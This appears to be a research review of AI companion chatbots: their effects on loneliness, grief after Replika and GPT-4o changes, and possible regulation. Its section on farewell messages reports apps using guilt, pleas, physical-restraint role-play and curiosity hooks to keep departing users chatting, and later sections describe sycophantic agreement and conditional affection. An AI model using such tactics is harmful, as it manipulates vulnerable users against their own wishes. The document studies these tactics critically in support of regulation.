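The formula gives its result in standard deviations. The table applies it to the trials that compared people given a chatbot for at least a week with people who had none. The real figures are probably somewhat lower, because adjusting for how lonely people were at the start makes a trial more sensitive.

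| Trial | Length | Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference | Chatbot users' loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Daily questions | 314 and 362 | 0.22 | Lower just after a chat |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Journal | About 99 | 0.40 | No difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | 78 and 77 | 0.45 | No difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | About 4,000 (planned) | 0.06 | Higher |

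If a few weeks of conversations with a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, the French trial would almost certainly detect it, but the two trials that found no difference would usually miss it. Their results therefore don't contradict the French one. The two trials would also usually miss a benefit of the same size, but they more or less rule out a large effect on the average person's loneliness, in either direction, from a few weeks with a chatbot.

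The results also depend on the comparison group. A chatbot did as well as another person after 15 minutes but worse after two weeks. It made no difference compared with a daily journal entry, and seemed slightly harmful compared with ordinary life. Ordinary life includes friends and relatives for most adults, so the French control group had contact that someone alone with a journal might lack. Trials that compare one chatbot with another, such as the one by Fang and colleagues, can't show how chatbots compare with these alternatives.

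The third difference is between people who choose to use AI and people whom researchers ask to use it. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre, found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI as a friend, a lover or a source of psychological support, and that people who were distressed or felt lonely were more likely to have one. Most participants in the trials were not looking for a companion. Someone who doesn't want to discuss her feelings with ChatGPT may find a month of it tedious, while someone who chose to do so may benefit more. But the person who chose it could also fare worse, since someone with no interest in a companion can easily drop it when the study ends. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who are about to download a companion and pay a random half of them to wait a few months.

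AI companions have mixed effects, as parasocial research predicts, but these differ somewhat from the effects of media figures. Like media figures, AI companions improve people's mood but do not lastingly reduce their loneliness. Unlike the media characters in Stein and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot also relieves loneliness temporarily. AI companions may also differ from media figures in whether they displace contact with other people. In Bond's pandemic panel, people grew closer to media figures while their friendships remained stable. The French trial suggests that regular personal conversations with AI slightly reduce people's contact with others, but no one has yet repeated the trial.

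### People with few alternatives

These average effects may not hold for very isolated people. A companion can't displace dinners with friends for a housebound widow who already eats alone every night. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC study, similarly says that university students have many opportunities to meet people, so companions could still be valuable for more isolated groups such as elderly adults.

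PsyPost describes a trial with 120 severely lonely students in which those who used Replika became less lonely than those who relied on standard psychological support activities. They also became less socially anxious and more confident with others. Very lonely people often feel better later in a study because they tend to join at a bad time, but random assignment should make this affect both groups equally. The result deserves to be taken seriously, though a trial of this size needs repeating.

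A pilot programme in New York gave a chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults and reported that their loneliness declined. If the programme had no similar group without a chatbot, this is weak evidence, because loneliness also fell in De Freitas and colleagues' control group, whose members only answered questions. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

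Users' accounts are consistent with this. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness gave it 4.7 stars on average, while its other reviews gave it 4.0. These numbers show that many people who use Replika for loneliness are grateful for it. We can't use them to estimate how often it helps, because people who tried it and found it useless may not have bothered to write a review.

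The timing of use also makes displacement less likely for some people. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025), people usually said they turned to chatbots for companionship or support when they were alone, and some did so late at night or when they couldn't sleep. A chatbot conversation after work on a Friday might take time away from other people, but one at three in the morning takes little, because hardly anyone has a friend who is glad to talk at that hour.

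The evidence does not show that the loneliest people benefit most. In Stein and colleagues' experiment, lonelier participants gained no more from thinking about a media character than others did. A companion could also make an isolated person less likely to look for company, which would matter more for a 25-year-old who has just moved to a new city than for a 90-year-old who can't leave home. But either of them may have no one else to talk to, and then a companion should be compared with being alone. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, people who spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do were 4.9 points lonelier at the end.

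## What happens when the companion changes or disappears

An AI companion lasts only as long as a company keeps it running, and people with nobody else to talk to have the most to lose if it stops. Since the early 2000s, parasocial researchers have studied a similar loss, which they call a parasocial breakup. The term covers both the end of a parasocial relationship, usually because the figure disappears, and the distress that follows. *Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024) cites an inventory of 60 years of parasocial research in which only 1% of the articles focused on breakups.

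### Losing a favourite character

Jonathan Cohen, an Israeli communication researcher, did much of the early work on parasocial breakups. In 2003, he first studied how people differ in their responses to them. In 2004, he asked 381 Israeli adults to imagine that their favourite television character was going off the air. They expected to feel much as they would after losing a friend. People with a stronger bond to the character and people with an anxious attachment style expected to be more upset.

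Keren Eyal and Cohen then studied a real ending by questioning 279 students after the last episode of the comedy *Friends*. They again found more distress among those with stronger bonds. Lonelier students were also more distressed, however strong their bond was. But the distress was milder than what people feel when a friendship ends. People may well expect such a loss to hurt more than it does, though the two studies aren't a clean comparison because they involved different people and different characters.

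Lather and Moyer-Gusé (2011) studied a temporary loss, when a television writers' strike took many series off the air. Viewers were upset even when they knew that their favourite characters would return. Those whose series had already come back by the time of the survey were about as distressed as those whose series still had an unclear future.

### Temporary, uncertain and final endings

Möri compared three kinds of ending. In a temporary ending, viewers know that the character will return, and in a final one they know that he won't. In an uncertain ending, they have seen every episode so far and don't know whether there will be more. Uncertain endings have become common because streaming services often release a whole season at once and decide later whether to make another.

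In the first of her two studies, she questioned separate groups of viewers before and after new seasons of *Emily in Paris*, *Bridgerton* and *Peaky Blinders*. In the second, she followed individual viewers through a new season of *Emily in Paris*, *Shadow and Bone* or *Never Have I Ever*. The table shows how much more distress viewers reported for each extra point of bond strength, with both measured on five-point scales. The number of viewers is in brackets.

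| Ending | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.45 (265) | 0.44 (142) |
| Uncertain | 0.46 (77) | 0.24 (95) |
| Final | 0.47 (98) | 0.50 (142) |

The second study is better evidence that the bond predicts distress, because it measured the bond before the season and the distress afterwards. Its figure for uncertain endings is half the figure for final ones, but each kind of ending came from a single series, so the difference may have more to do with *Shadow and Bone* than with uncertainty.

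Most viewers were not very upset, with average distress in both studies between about 1.5 and 2.3 out of 5. Distress was higher after the final season of *Peaky Blinders* than during an earlier break between seasons (2.02 compared with 1.72, or about a third of a standard deviation). But it averaged 2.22 both before and after the final season of *Never Have I Ever*. Loneliness strengthened the link between bond and distress in the first study, though only for temporary endings, and had no effect in the second.

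Viewers also seem to find replacements easily. After finishing a season, 41% to 50% said they would watch more of other series, while only about a fifth planned to rewatch old episodes.

If losing an AI companion is like losing a television character, the most attached users should suffer most, and the average user should be only mildly upset. Anxious people should find the loss harder than others do. It may also matter whether the loss is temporary, uncertain or final, but the television studies don't agree on how much.

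### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on the app. Luka, the company behind Replika, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Luka had not warned its users, roughly half of whom were in a romantic relationship with their companion. They didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last, so for them the ending was uncertain. For many it was also temporary, because on 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

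De Freitas and three colleagues studied the episode in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify the emotions in them. The percentages of negative posts below are calculated from their daily averages.

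| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25%) | 141 (38%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but mostly because people were posting four times as often. The share of posts that were negative is a fairer measure, and it also rose sharply. No such increase occurred at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic roleplay almost certainly caused this one.

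It is harder to tell how much of this was grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika entirely. Other posts came from angry customers, and five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mentioned mental health problems. Some people had paid for a feature that no longer existed, which would annoy users of any app.

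These posts can't show how common distress was among Replika's users, because they come only from people who chose to write, and no one measured how attached the writers were beforehand. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that a separate survey, taken shortly after the update, found more mourning and worse mental health among users who felt that their companion had become someone else. This is closer to what we want to know, but a user who is already depressed may also be more likely to feel that her companion has changed.

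### What users expect to feel

De Freitas and his colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they were fond of no longer existed. To separate grief from ordinary disappointment, the researchers had the users rate each on a scale of up to 100 points.

| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

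Users expected to mourn Replika more than any other product in the survey, including their car and their favourite game character, but less than a pet. They expected to be just as disappointed to lose their favourite app (75.4), but to mourn it less. Users evidently see losing a companion as more than losing a useful service.

The sample was not typical, however, because Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post the survey in the company's official forums, where devoted users are likely to gather. The comparison between Cohen's two studies also suggests that imagined feelings may not predict real ones well.

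In two experiments with a wider range of companion users, researchers tested what makes a change feel like a loss. They randomly assigned 320 people in the first and 302 in the second to imagine different updates to their companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change in behaviour | 8.5 |
| First | Companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| First | The same, but the user can restore the old version | 39.0 |
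| Second | No change in behaviour | 13.9 |
| Second | Companion understands the user better | 21.4 |
| Second | Companion can love many users at once | 40.0 |

In the last scenario, participants learned that their companion was now "deeply in love with over 600 other users". They agreed that it had become more capable, but they still expected to mourn the old one. Even when the companion had only become better at understanding them, it seemed a little less like the same companion. A company that tests only whether an update improves performance could therefore miss the harm to attached users.

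The option to restore the old version reduced mourning by about 12 points, a moderate effect (d = 0.44). The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the option itself must have caused the difference, which is some evidence that reversible losses hurt less. But participants were predicting how they would feel. Mourning also stayed far higher than when nothing had changed, perhaps because it is hard to trust a companion again after it has rejected you. In a fourth version of the first experiment, people whose companion had not changed were told that they could go back to the original, and they expected to mourn more (16.2) than those who weren't offered this. The offer may have made them suspect a change they couldn't see.

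### GPT-4o and GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old one. The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT's old model* (2025) reported that users found GPT-5 less chatty and less fun. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a Syracuse University researcher's analysis of 1,482 of these posts. About 27% showed emotional attachment, such as giving GPT-4o a name or calling it a friend, so most showed no sign of a personal bond even though they were part of a campaign to save the model. The researcher concluded that the main cause of the protest was OpenAI's decision to switch models without giving users a choice, rather than attachment alone. This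 is plausible, since people also object when a company removes software they use for work.

*Mourning the loss of AI companions* compares this event with the one at Replika. Both led to a backlash, but De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and a stronger sense that the companion's personality had gone completely. This fits the prediction that stronger bonds cause more distress, since Replika users felt much closer to their companion than ChatGPT users did to theirs. But the events also differed, because GPT-5 was less chatty, while Replika's companions had begun to reject their partners.

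It is better to compare users of the same product. For both products, users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old chatbot back. Together with the survey of Replika users, this makes it likely that the main finding from television also applies to chatbots. Strictly speaking, that is still untested, because none of these studies measured attachment before a real loss and distress after it. Someone who has just lost a chatbot may describe the relationship as closer than she would have a week earlier.

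GPT-4o could have provided a good test of how reversible and final losses differ. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, restored it in August 2025, and retired it in February 2026, so many of the same people lost it twice. If researchers had questioned the same users both times, they could have seen whether the second loss was harder because it was final or easier because people had been through it before.

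### The same name, a different partner

A television character usually disappears when the series ends. After an update, an AI companion may keep its name, face and record of past conversations but behave like a stranger. The nearest equivalent on television is a new actor taking over a role, but viewers can see that change. A companion's user may not be sure whether anything has changed, or whether the change is permanent.

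Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the change or disappearance of a companion an ambiguous loss, grief researchers' term for a loss that people can neither confirm nor rule out. The MIT Media Lab researchers closely read about 800 Reddit posts about companions that had changed or disappeared. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software it ran on. One who had moved a companion to another app wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid".

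Because users separate the two, they have to decide which of them is responsible when the companion changes. Their answers seemed to affect what they did next:

- **The company.** The companion is still itself but trapped behind new restrictions. These users asked for help, tried to get around the restrictions or rebuilt the companion elsewhere.
- **The companion.** It has become someone else, or has chosen to end the relationship. These users mostly looked back on what they had lost and rarely tried to reverse it.
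- **Both, because they are the same thing.** A few users believed that each model was a different being, so a new model could not be their old companion even if it had the same memories. They tended to accept the loss.

After the Replika update, a man whose companion suddenly said "let's change the subject" could conclude that she no longer wanted him or that Replika's maker, Luka, was censoring her. The first belief feels like rejection. Blaming Luka protects his idea of her but gives him a reason to keep trying to get her back. It may also lead him to see a safety measure as an attack on someone he loves and look for ways around it.

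Users who thought the change was reversible often tried repeatedly to repair the companion. One user kept loading old conversations into a new version, which would work for a while and then fail. The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to accept it and move on.

This seems to contradict the experiment in which the option to restore the old companion reduced mourning. The difference is probably that participants in the experiment were promised a way back that would work, while the Reddit users only hoped for one. If so, uncertainty may do more harm to companion users than to television viewers, because companion users can always try another prompt, while viewers of a cancelled series can only wait.

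The Reddit evidence for this is weak, however. People who still hope to repair a companion have reason to post for help, while those who have accepted the loss may not post at all. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that their software flagged more than 80,000 posts about lost or changed companions, which is probably an overcount. That was 28% of the posts they collected, but when they read a random sample themselves, they found such discussions in only 10%.

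People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to cope better. One user said the companion had helped them realise they were transgender and come out, and they left to live that life offline. However, people who choose to leave have often started to detach already, so this doesn't show that letting users choose the moment would make a forced ending easier. Choosing to leave doesn't prevent distress. Children who outgrow programmes such as *Sesame Street* still miss the characters, according to research Möri cites.

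### When the whole service closes

When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user whom Scientific American calls Mike lost his companion, Anne. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, who was studying Soulmate's users. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Banks found that people moved between seeing the shutdown as a product withdrawal, a breakup and a death, and some held digital funerals.

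Mike's hope suggests that even a shutdown may not feel final. When *Friends* ended, viewers couldn't make convincing new episodes themselves, but someone with saved conversations can try to recreate a companion in another app. Being able to try may comfort some people and keep others from accepting the loss.

Research on these losses is at an early stage. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, mostly based on interviews, one-time surveys and online posts. Users described crying, insomnia and depression, but most of this evidence is self-reported rather than from clinical tests. The studies therefore show that some people suffer a great deal, but not how many do or for how long. The review included only open-access papers, so it may have missed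 some evidence.

Grief after a real loss isn't necessarily a sign of a disorder. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular companion changes, and whose daily lives suffer as a result. It presents this as a hypothesis, and researchers have not yet shown that the condition is distinct from strong attachment, general dependence on AI or an understandable reaction to loss.

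A much larger shutdown than Soulmate's may be coming. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), dated 12 October, Character.AI announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and would try to sell itself under court supervision. The service was still running at the time, but the company said it would close it if no suitable buyer came forward. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families have filed several lawsuits against the company, saying their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a change some users called "absolute hell".

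Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, so even if only 1% were strongly attached, a shutdown would affect 200,000 such users. They are like viewers waiting to learn whether their series will return, except that they can still talk to the characters.

The sale or shutdown of a companion app also gives researchers a rare chance to study a loss they can anticipate. They could measure users' attachment, attachment style and loneliness now, and question the same people again afterward. Developers of a 15-item scale of attachment to AI have already tested it with 1,259 people. Zhang and colleagues also have two rounds of answers from 439 Character.AI users about their habits and well-being, which they could build on.

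## Design features that could be regulated

Lawmakers can't do much about how lonely people are or how much they fear abandonment, but they can regulate how a company builds and runs a companion. Many of its choices might contribute to attachment or dependence, from how warm the companion is to what it writes when someone tries to leave. Four questions help to decide which of them are worth regulating:

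1. Is there causal evidence that the feature increases attachment or dependence?
2. How large is the effect?
3. Can a rule define the feature clearly enough for someone to test whether a company complies?
4. What would users lose without it?

A restriction can be easy to enforce but ineffective. An inspector could check that a companion has no voice, for example, but banning voices would be pointless if they don't make people more attached. Attachment is also not a harm in itself, so evidence that a feature makes people fond of a companion is a weaker reason to restrict it than evidence that it makes the companion harder to leave.

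### Messages that discourage leaving

Unlike television viewers, chatbot users often say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of conversations with each of two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave, and respond.

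To find out how apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers had a language model play the user in six of them. The model exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
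| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, it described physically holding the user back.

Later summaries leave out Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast because they expected it to behave better. De Freitas writes in his paper on attachment that the audit covered five platforms, all of which used these tactics, and Karpas (2026) also mentions five in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish too. With Flourish included, the figure is 374 of 1,200 replies, or 31%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which matches neither calculation.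 The most accurate summary is that five of the six apps used manipulative replies, and that those five did so after 37% of goodbyes.

Flourish shows that an AI companion can let users leave without manipulating them, although finding no manipulation in 200 replies doesn't prove that it never happens. If 1.5% of its replies were manipulative, about one in 20 audits of that size would still find none. A regulator would need a larger sample to rule out lower rates.

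#### Whether the messages work

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye, and the researchers randomised Jessie's reply. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows their average responses.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds before leaving | Messages sent |
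|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's most quoted result is that they increased engagement, measured by number of messages, by up to 14 times. That figure is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

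One manipulative tactic was the line "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and most people would probably ask what the thing was. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. After repeated pleas, one participant assured the AI companion, Jessie, that she had been "more than enough".

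Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as when people told Jessie off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why participants stayed, and the plea not to be abandoned was among the least effective tactics. This fits poorly with De Freitas's theory that such appeals work by making users feel responsible for the companion, but it doesn't refute it, because few people feel responsible for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so it doesn't need a bond to work.

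These experiments therefore show that a message can delay someone who wants to leave, but not that it makes anyone more attached or dependent. The researchers list the effects of repeated exposure, and of exposure on adolescents, among the open questions.

Accounts from long-term users suggest that the pressure can be greater in an established relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that said they needed the user and made their love depend on how much the user invested. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it that she loved it. When another user's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the concert was to her. A rule that covered only replies to farewells would miss both cases. These accounts can't show how common such behaviour is.

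#### What a rule could require

Competition may get rid of the crudest tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 74 for physical restraint, 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for the hint. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop threats, but not to drop the hint, which is the most effective tactic. Public awareness might help a little, since De Freitas's 2026 webinar summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* says that people who notice the manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

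A rule could bar the first reply to a goodbye from asking the user to stay, describing the companion as hurt or introducing a new reason to continue. Regulators could use the audit as a compliance test with few changes. The two people who classified the replies agreed almost perfectly, but they had also written the categories, so a regulator should check that outsiders agree too. Users would lose little, because the companion could still give a friendly reply such as "Goodbye and take care."

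The rule would need an exception for users who may be saying goodbye because they are thinking of suicide, when the right reply is to keep them talking and direct them to help. Role-play is a harder case, because someone who has chosen a possessive vampire as her companion may want him to seize her arm. The companion could stay in character during the story and drop the character once she writes that she is logging off.

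Fixed messages are simpler to regulate than generated ones because every user sees the same text, so a regulator can read it once and decide whether to allow it. For example, Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

### Warmth and claims of feeling

There is direct causal evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour affects attachment, but no such evidence for farewell messages. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this behaviour raised separation distress by six points out of 100, and attachment was strongest when the behaviour was moderate. The effect is modest for the average person, but a company's choice of style applies to all of its users.

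The trial also suggests that people would miss some of this behaviour less than they expect, because the warm versions lost much of their extra appeal by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train AI on people's immediate preferences, which overstate how much they will like relationship-seeking behaviour later. A company that follows those preferences may make its chatbot warmer than its regular users want.

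A rule that made companions cold would remove one of their main benefits, the brief relief from loneliness that a caring chatbot gives. Lawmakers would need to know which behaviours cause attachment, but they can't learn this from the trial because its researchers changed humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience all at once.

Claims of lived experience look like the easiest design feature to prohibit. A companion can comfort someone whose father has died without pretending to have lost its own, and an inspector can check compliance by asking the companion about its childhood. But if users become attached because companions are kind or agreeable, the prohibition would make companions more honest without reducing attachment. A trial that removed one feature at a time could show which ones cause attachment.

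De Freitas proposes keeping features that support a secure attachment, such as constant availability, validation and empathic replies, and removing those that exploit the user's wish to give care, such as simulated distress and guilt appeals. This distinction is sensible because it separates comfort from pressure, but it is based more on attachment theory than on trials. Some cases will also be hard to classify, such as "I missed you", which could be a friendly greeting or a reproach.

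Rules about human names and faces have less evidence behind them. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a bond depends on how far the AI can present itself as an autonomous entity, not merely on human-like cues. They relied on a one-time survey, but people's reactions to the faceless Study Bot are consistent with their conclusion.

### Memory, voice and flattery

Memory is easy to define and test. An inspector can tell a companion about her dog on Monday and ask for the dog's name on Tuesday. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month of memory had little effect on attachment, so limiting attachment isn't a good reason to restrict it. Users who have worked to restore a companion's lost memories would also object.

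Privacy is a better reason than attachment to regulate a companion's memory. Participants in the British trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, higher than any other sign of attachment, and a companion that remembers keeps what they share. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control the memory. A rule could let users see what the companion has stored and delete any of it, which would have little downside even if it did not reduce attachment.

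People who confide more tend to fare worse. Hwang and colleagues link confiding to greater dependence, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) links it to lower well-being among people who use chatbots for companionship. Both findings are correlations, and they may partly reflect that unhappy people have more to confide.

An engaging voice had no significant effect on dependence or loneliness in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues. It may matter more in a romantic companion than in a general-purpose assistant, but for now there is no good case for regulating it.

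The effect of flattery on attachment is uncertain because the warmer versions in the British trial were also more sycophantic. *CoMPASS* gives the example of a chatbot that agrees with a false mathematical claim, which is sycophantic but does nothing to encourage a bond. The same paper cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. If that happens to real users, it is a reason to limit flattery whether or not flattery makes them attached.

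Testers can measure sycophancy on questions with known answers by checking whether the chatbot gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. This works less well for personal questions, such as whether a woman was right to shout at her sister, because testers have no known answer to check against. A companion can acknowledge that the woman was hurt without agreeing that her sister deserved it, but a rule could hardly specify how.

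### Romantic role-play

Attachment to an AI companion may lead to romance, rather than the other way round. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and many grieved when it changed, but this is consistent with either explanation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who had been asking a chatbot for advice about her boyfriend and then suggested that she and the chatbot date instead. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomise whether a companion accepts such an offer.

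Few parasocial studies deal with romantic bonds, so the case for restricting romantic role-play must depend mostly on other reasons, such as protecting children from sexual content. Sexual content is also easier to define than romance, because regulators writing a rule against romance would have to decide whether a companion may tell a user that it loves talking to her.

Restricting romantic role-play would take it away from adults who enjoy it, and existing users would lose it suddenly, as Replika's did in 2023. Lawmakers could soften the loss by applying the restriction only to new accounts or by giving current users time to adjust.

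### Notifications, daily rewards and time limits

Notifications can bring users back to the app when they weren't thinking about their companion, whereas farewell messages can only delay users who are already there. Rewards for daily use, such as a streak that resets after a missed day, give users a reason to open the app when they have nothing to say. Notifications and rewards could both plausibly encourage users to keep returning out of habit, without enjoyment.

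The trials by Kirk, Fang, and Guingrich and Graziano can't show whether notifications and rewards increase attachment, because the researchers told participants how often to use the chatbot. A notification makes little difference to someone who has already agreed to log in every day. A better test would switch off notifications and rewards for a random half of a companion's ordinary users, then compare how often each group returned, how much they enjoyed using it and how they felt when they couldn't use it.

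Compliance with a rule limiting notifications would be simple to check. An inspector could open an account, chat for a few days, leave it idle for a week and record every message that arrived. A notification saying that the companion was lonely would also be a guilt appeal. Some people would miss being asked each morning how they slept, so the rule could turn notifications off by default and let users turn them on. Because users would lose so little, lawmakers might reasonably accept weaker evidence for this rule than for a ban on romance.

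The evidence for time limits is weaker than it first appears. Heavy users in several studies were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these problems. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks tested a much more drastic change than stopping after an hour.

Time spent is also a poor guide to who is at risk. A one-hour limit would interrupt someone writing a long story with her companion but would not affect a man who turns to his for ten minutes whenever he is afraid. Users who reached the limit could switch to another app or a general-purpose chatbot. The limit might also cut off someone with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning, just when the conversation was helping most. Letting users set their own limits avoids most of these problems, though the people who most need limits may be the least likely to set them.

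Limits on chatbot use may matter less than what people do instead. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users cut down by writing, gaming, drawing or taking up other hobbies, and that building relationships with people helped most for those who had become emotionally attached. These are users' own accounts, and people who make new friends may already have been losing interest in the chatbot. Still, the accounts are a reason to doubt that locking users out would be enough.

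### Notice before a change or shutdown

A sudden change to an AI companion can hurt users even if the company did nothing to make them more attached, so advance notice of changes should be judged by whether it reduces distress. The experimental evidence is indirect because it concerns the option to restore an old version, not notice. That option reduced how much people expected to mourn.

Scientific American reported that Soulmate's users realised the app was in trouble a few days before it closed and could say goodbye. Some still held digital funerals. Without a similar group that had no warning, it is unclear whether the warning reduced their distress. Viewers of *Never Have I Ever* were as upset before its final season as after it, so advance notice might bring some of the distress forward.

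A rule could require companies to tell users a set number of days before a shutdown and let them download their conversations. Such a rule would be easy to write and have almost no downside for users, though its benefit is uncertain. A company that has run out of money may not be able to keep its servers on for that long, so the rule might also require companies to set money aside.

Changes are harder to define because companies adjust their models often, and users disagree about what counts as a different companion. Requiring notice of every adjustment would produce so many warnings that users would ignore them. A narrower rule could require notice only when a company replaces the underlying model or removes a kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play. It would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, since a company that discovers its companion is encouraging self-harm shouldn't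 have to wait a month to fix it.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

Lawmakers favor reminders more than any of the other measures. Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbot safety rely on disclosure, and that many would require the chatbot to repeat at intervals that it isn't human. Parasocial research gives little reason to expect such reminders to reduce attachment. Viewers of *Friends* knew that its characters were invented and were still upset when the series ended.

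The same seems true of machines. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature that "died" if its owner neglected it. Owners knew that it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that this doesn't change how they respond. This is consistent with the guilt some Reddit users felt towards companions they knew were artificial.

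Reminders may also do harm, as Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They worry that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A widower who has nobody else to talk to may take each reminder to mean that he is alone. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them, and a reminder could reassure them that it is safe to say more.

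The two researchers argue this but did not test it, and they still think reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they are urging other researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Specialists therefore still regarded the effect of reminders on dependence as an open question when lawmakers began to require them.

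UBC researchers who studied chatbot addiction are more hopeful. They think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. If so, a clear statement at the start might correct that mistake, even if repeating it every few hours adds nothing. Luria and the UBC team disagree about how many users make this mistake, and the number may well differ between adults and young children.

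The wording of a disclosure matters because a user may know that her companion is software and still believe that it loves her. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends a fuller statement that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings or experience and can't replace human care. But if the companion then writes that it has missed her all day, she may find that more convincing than the disclosure. Preventing the companion from making such claims would address her belief more directly.

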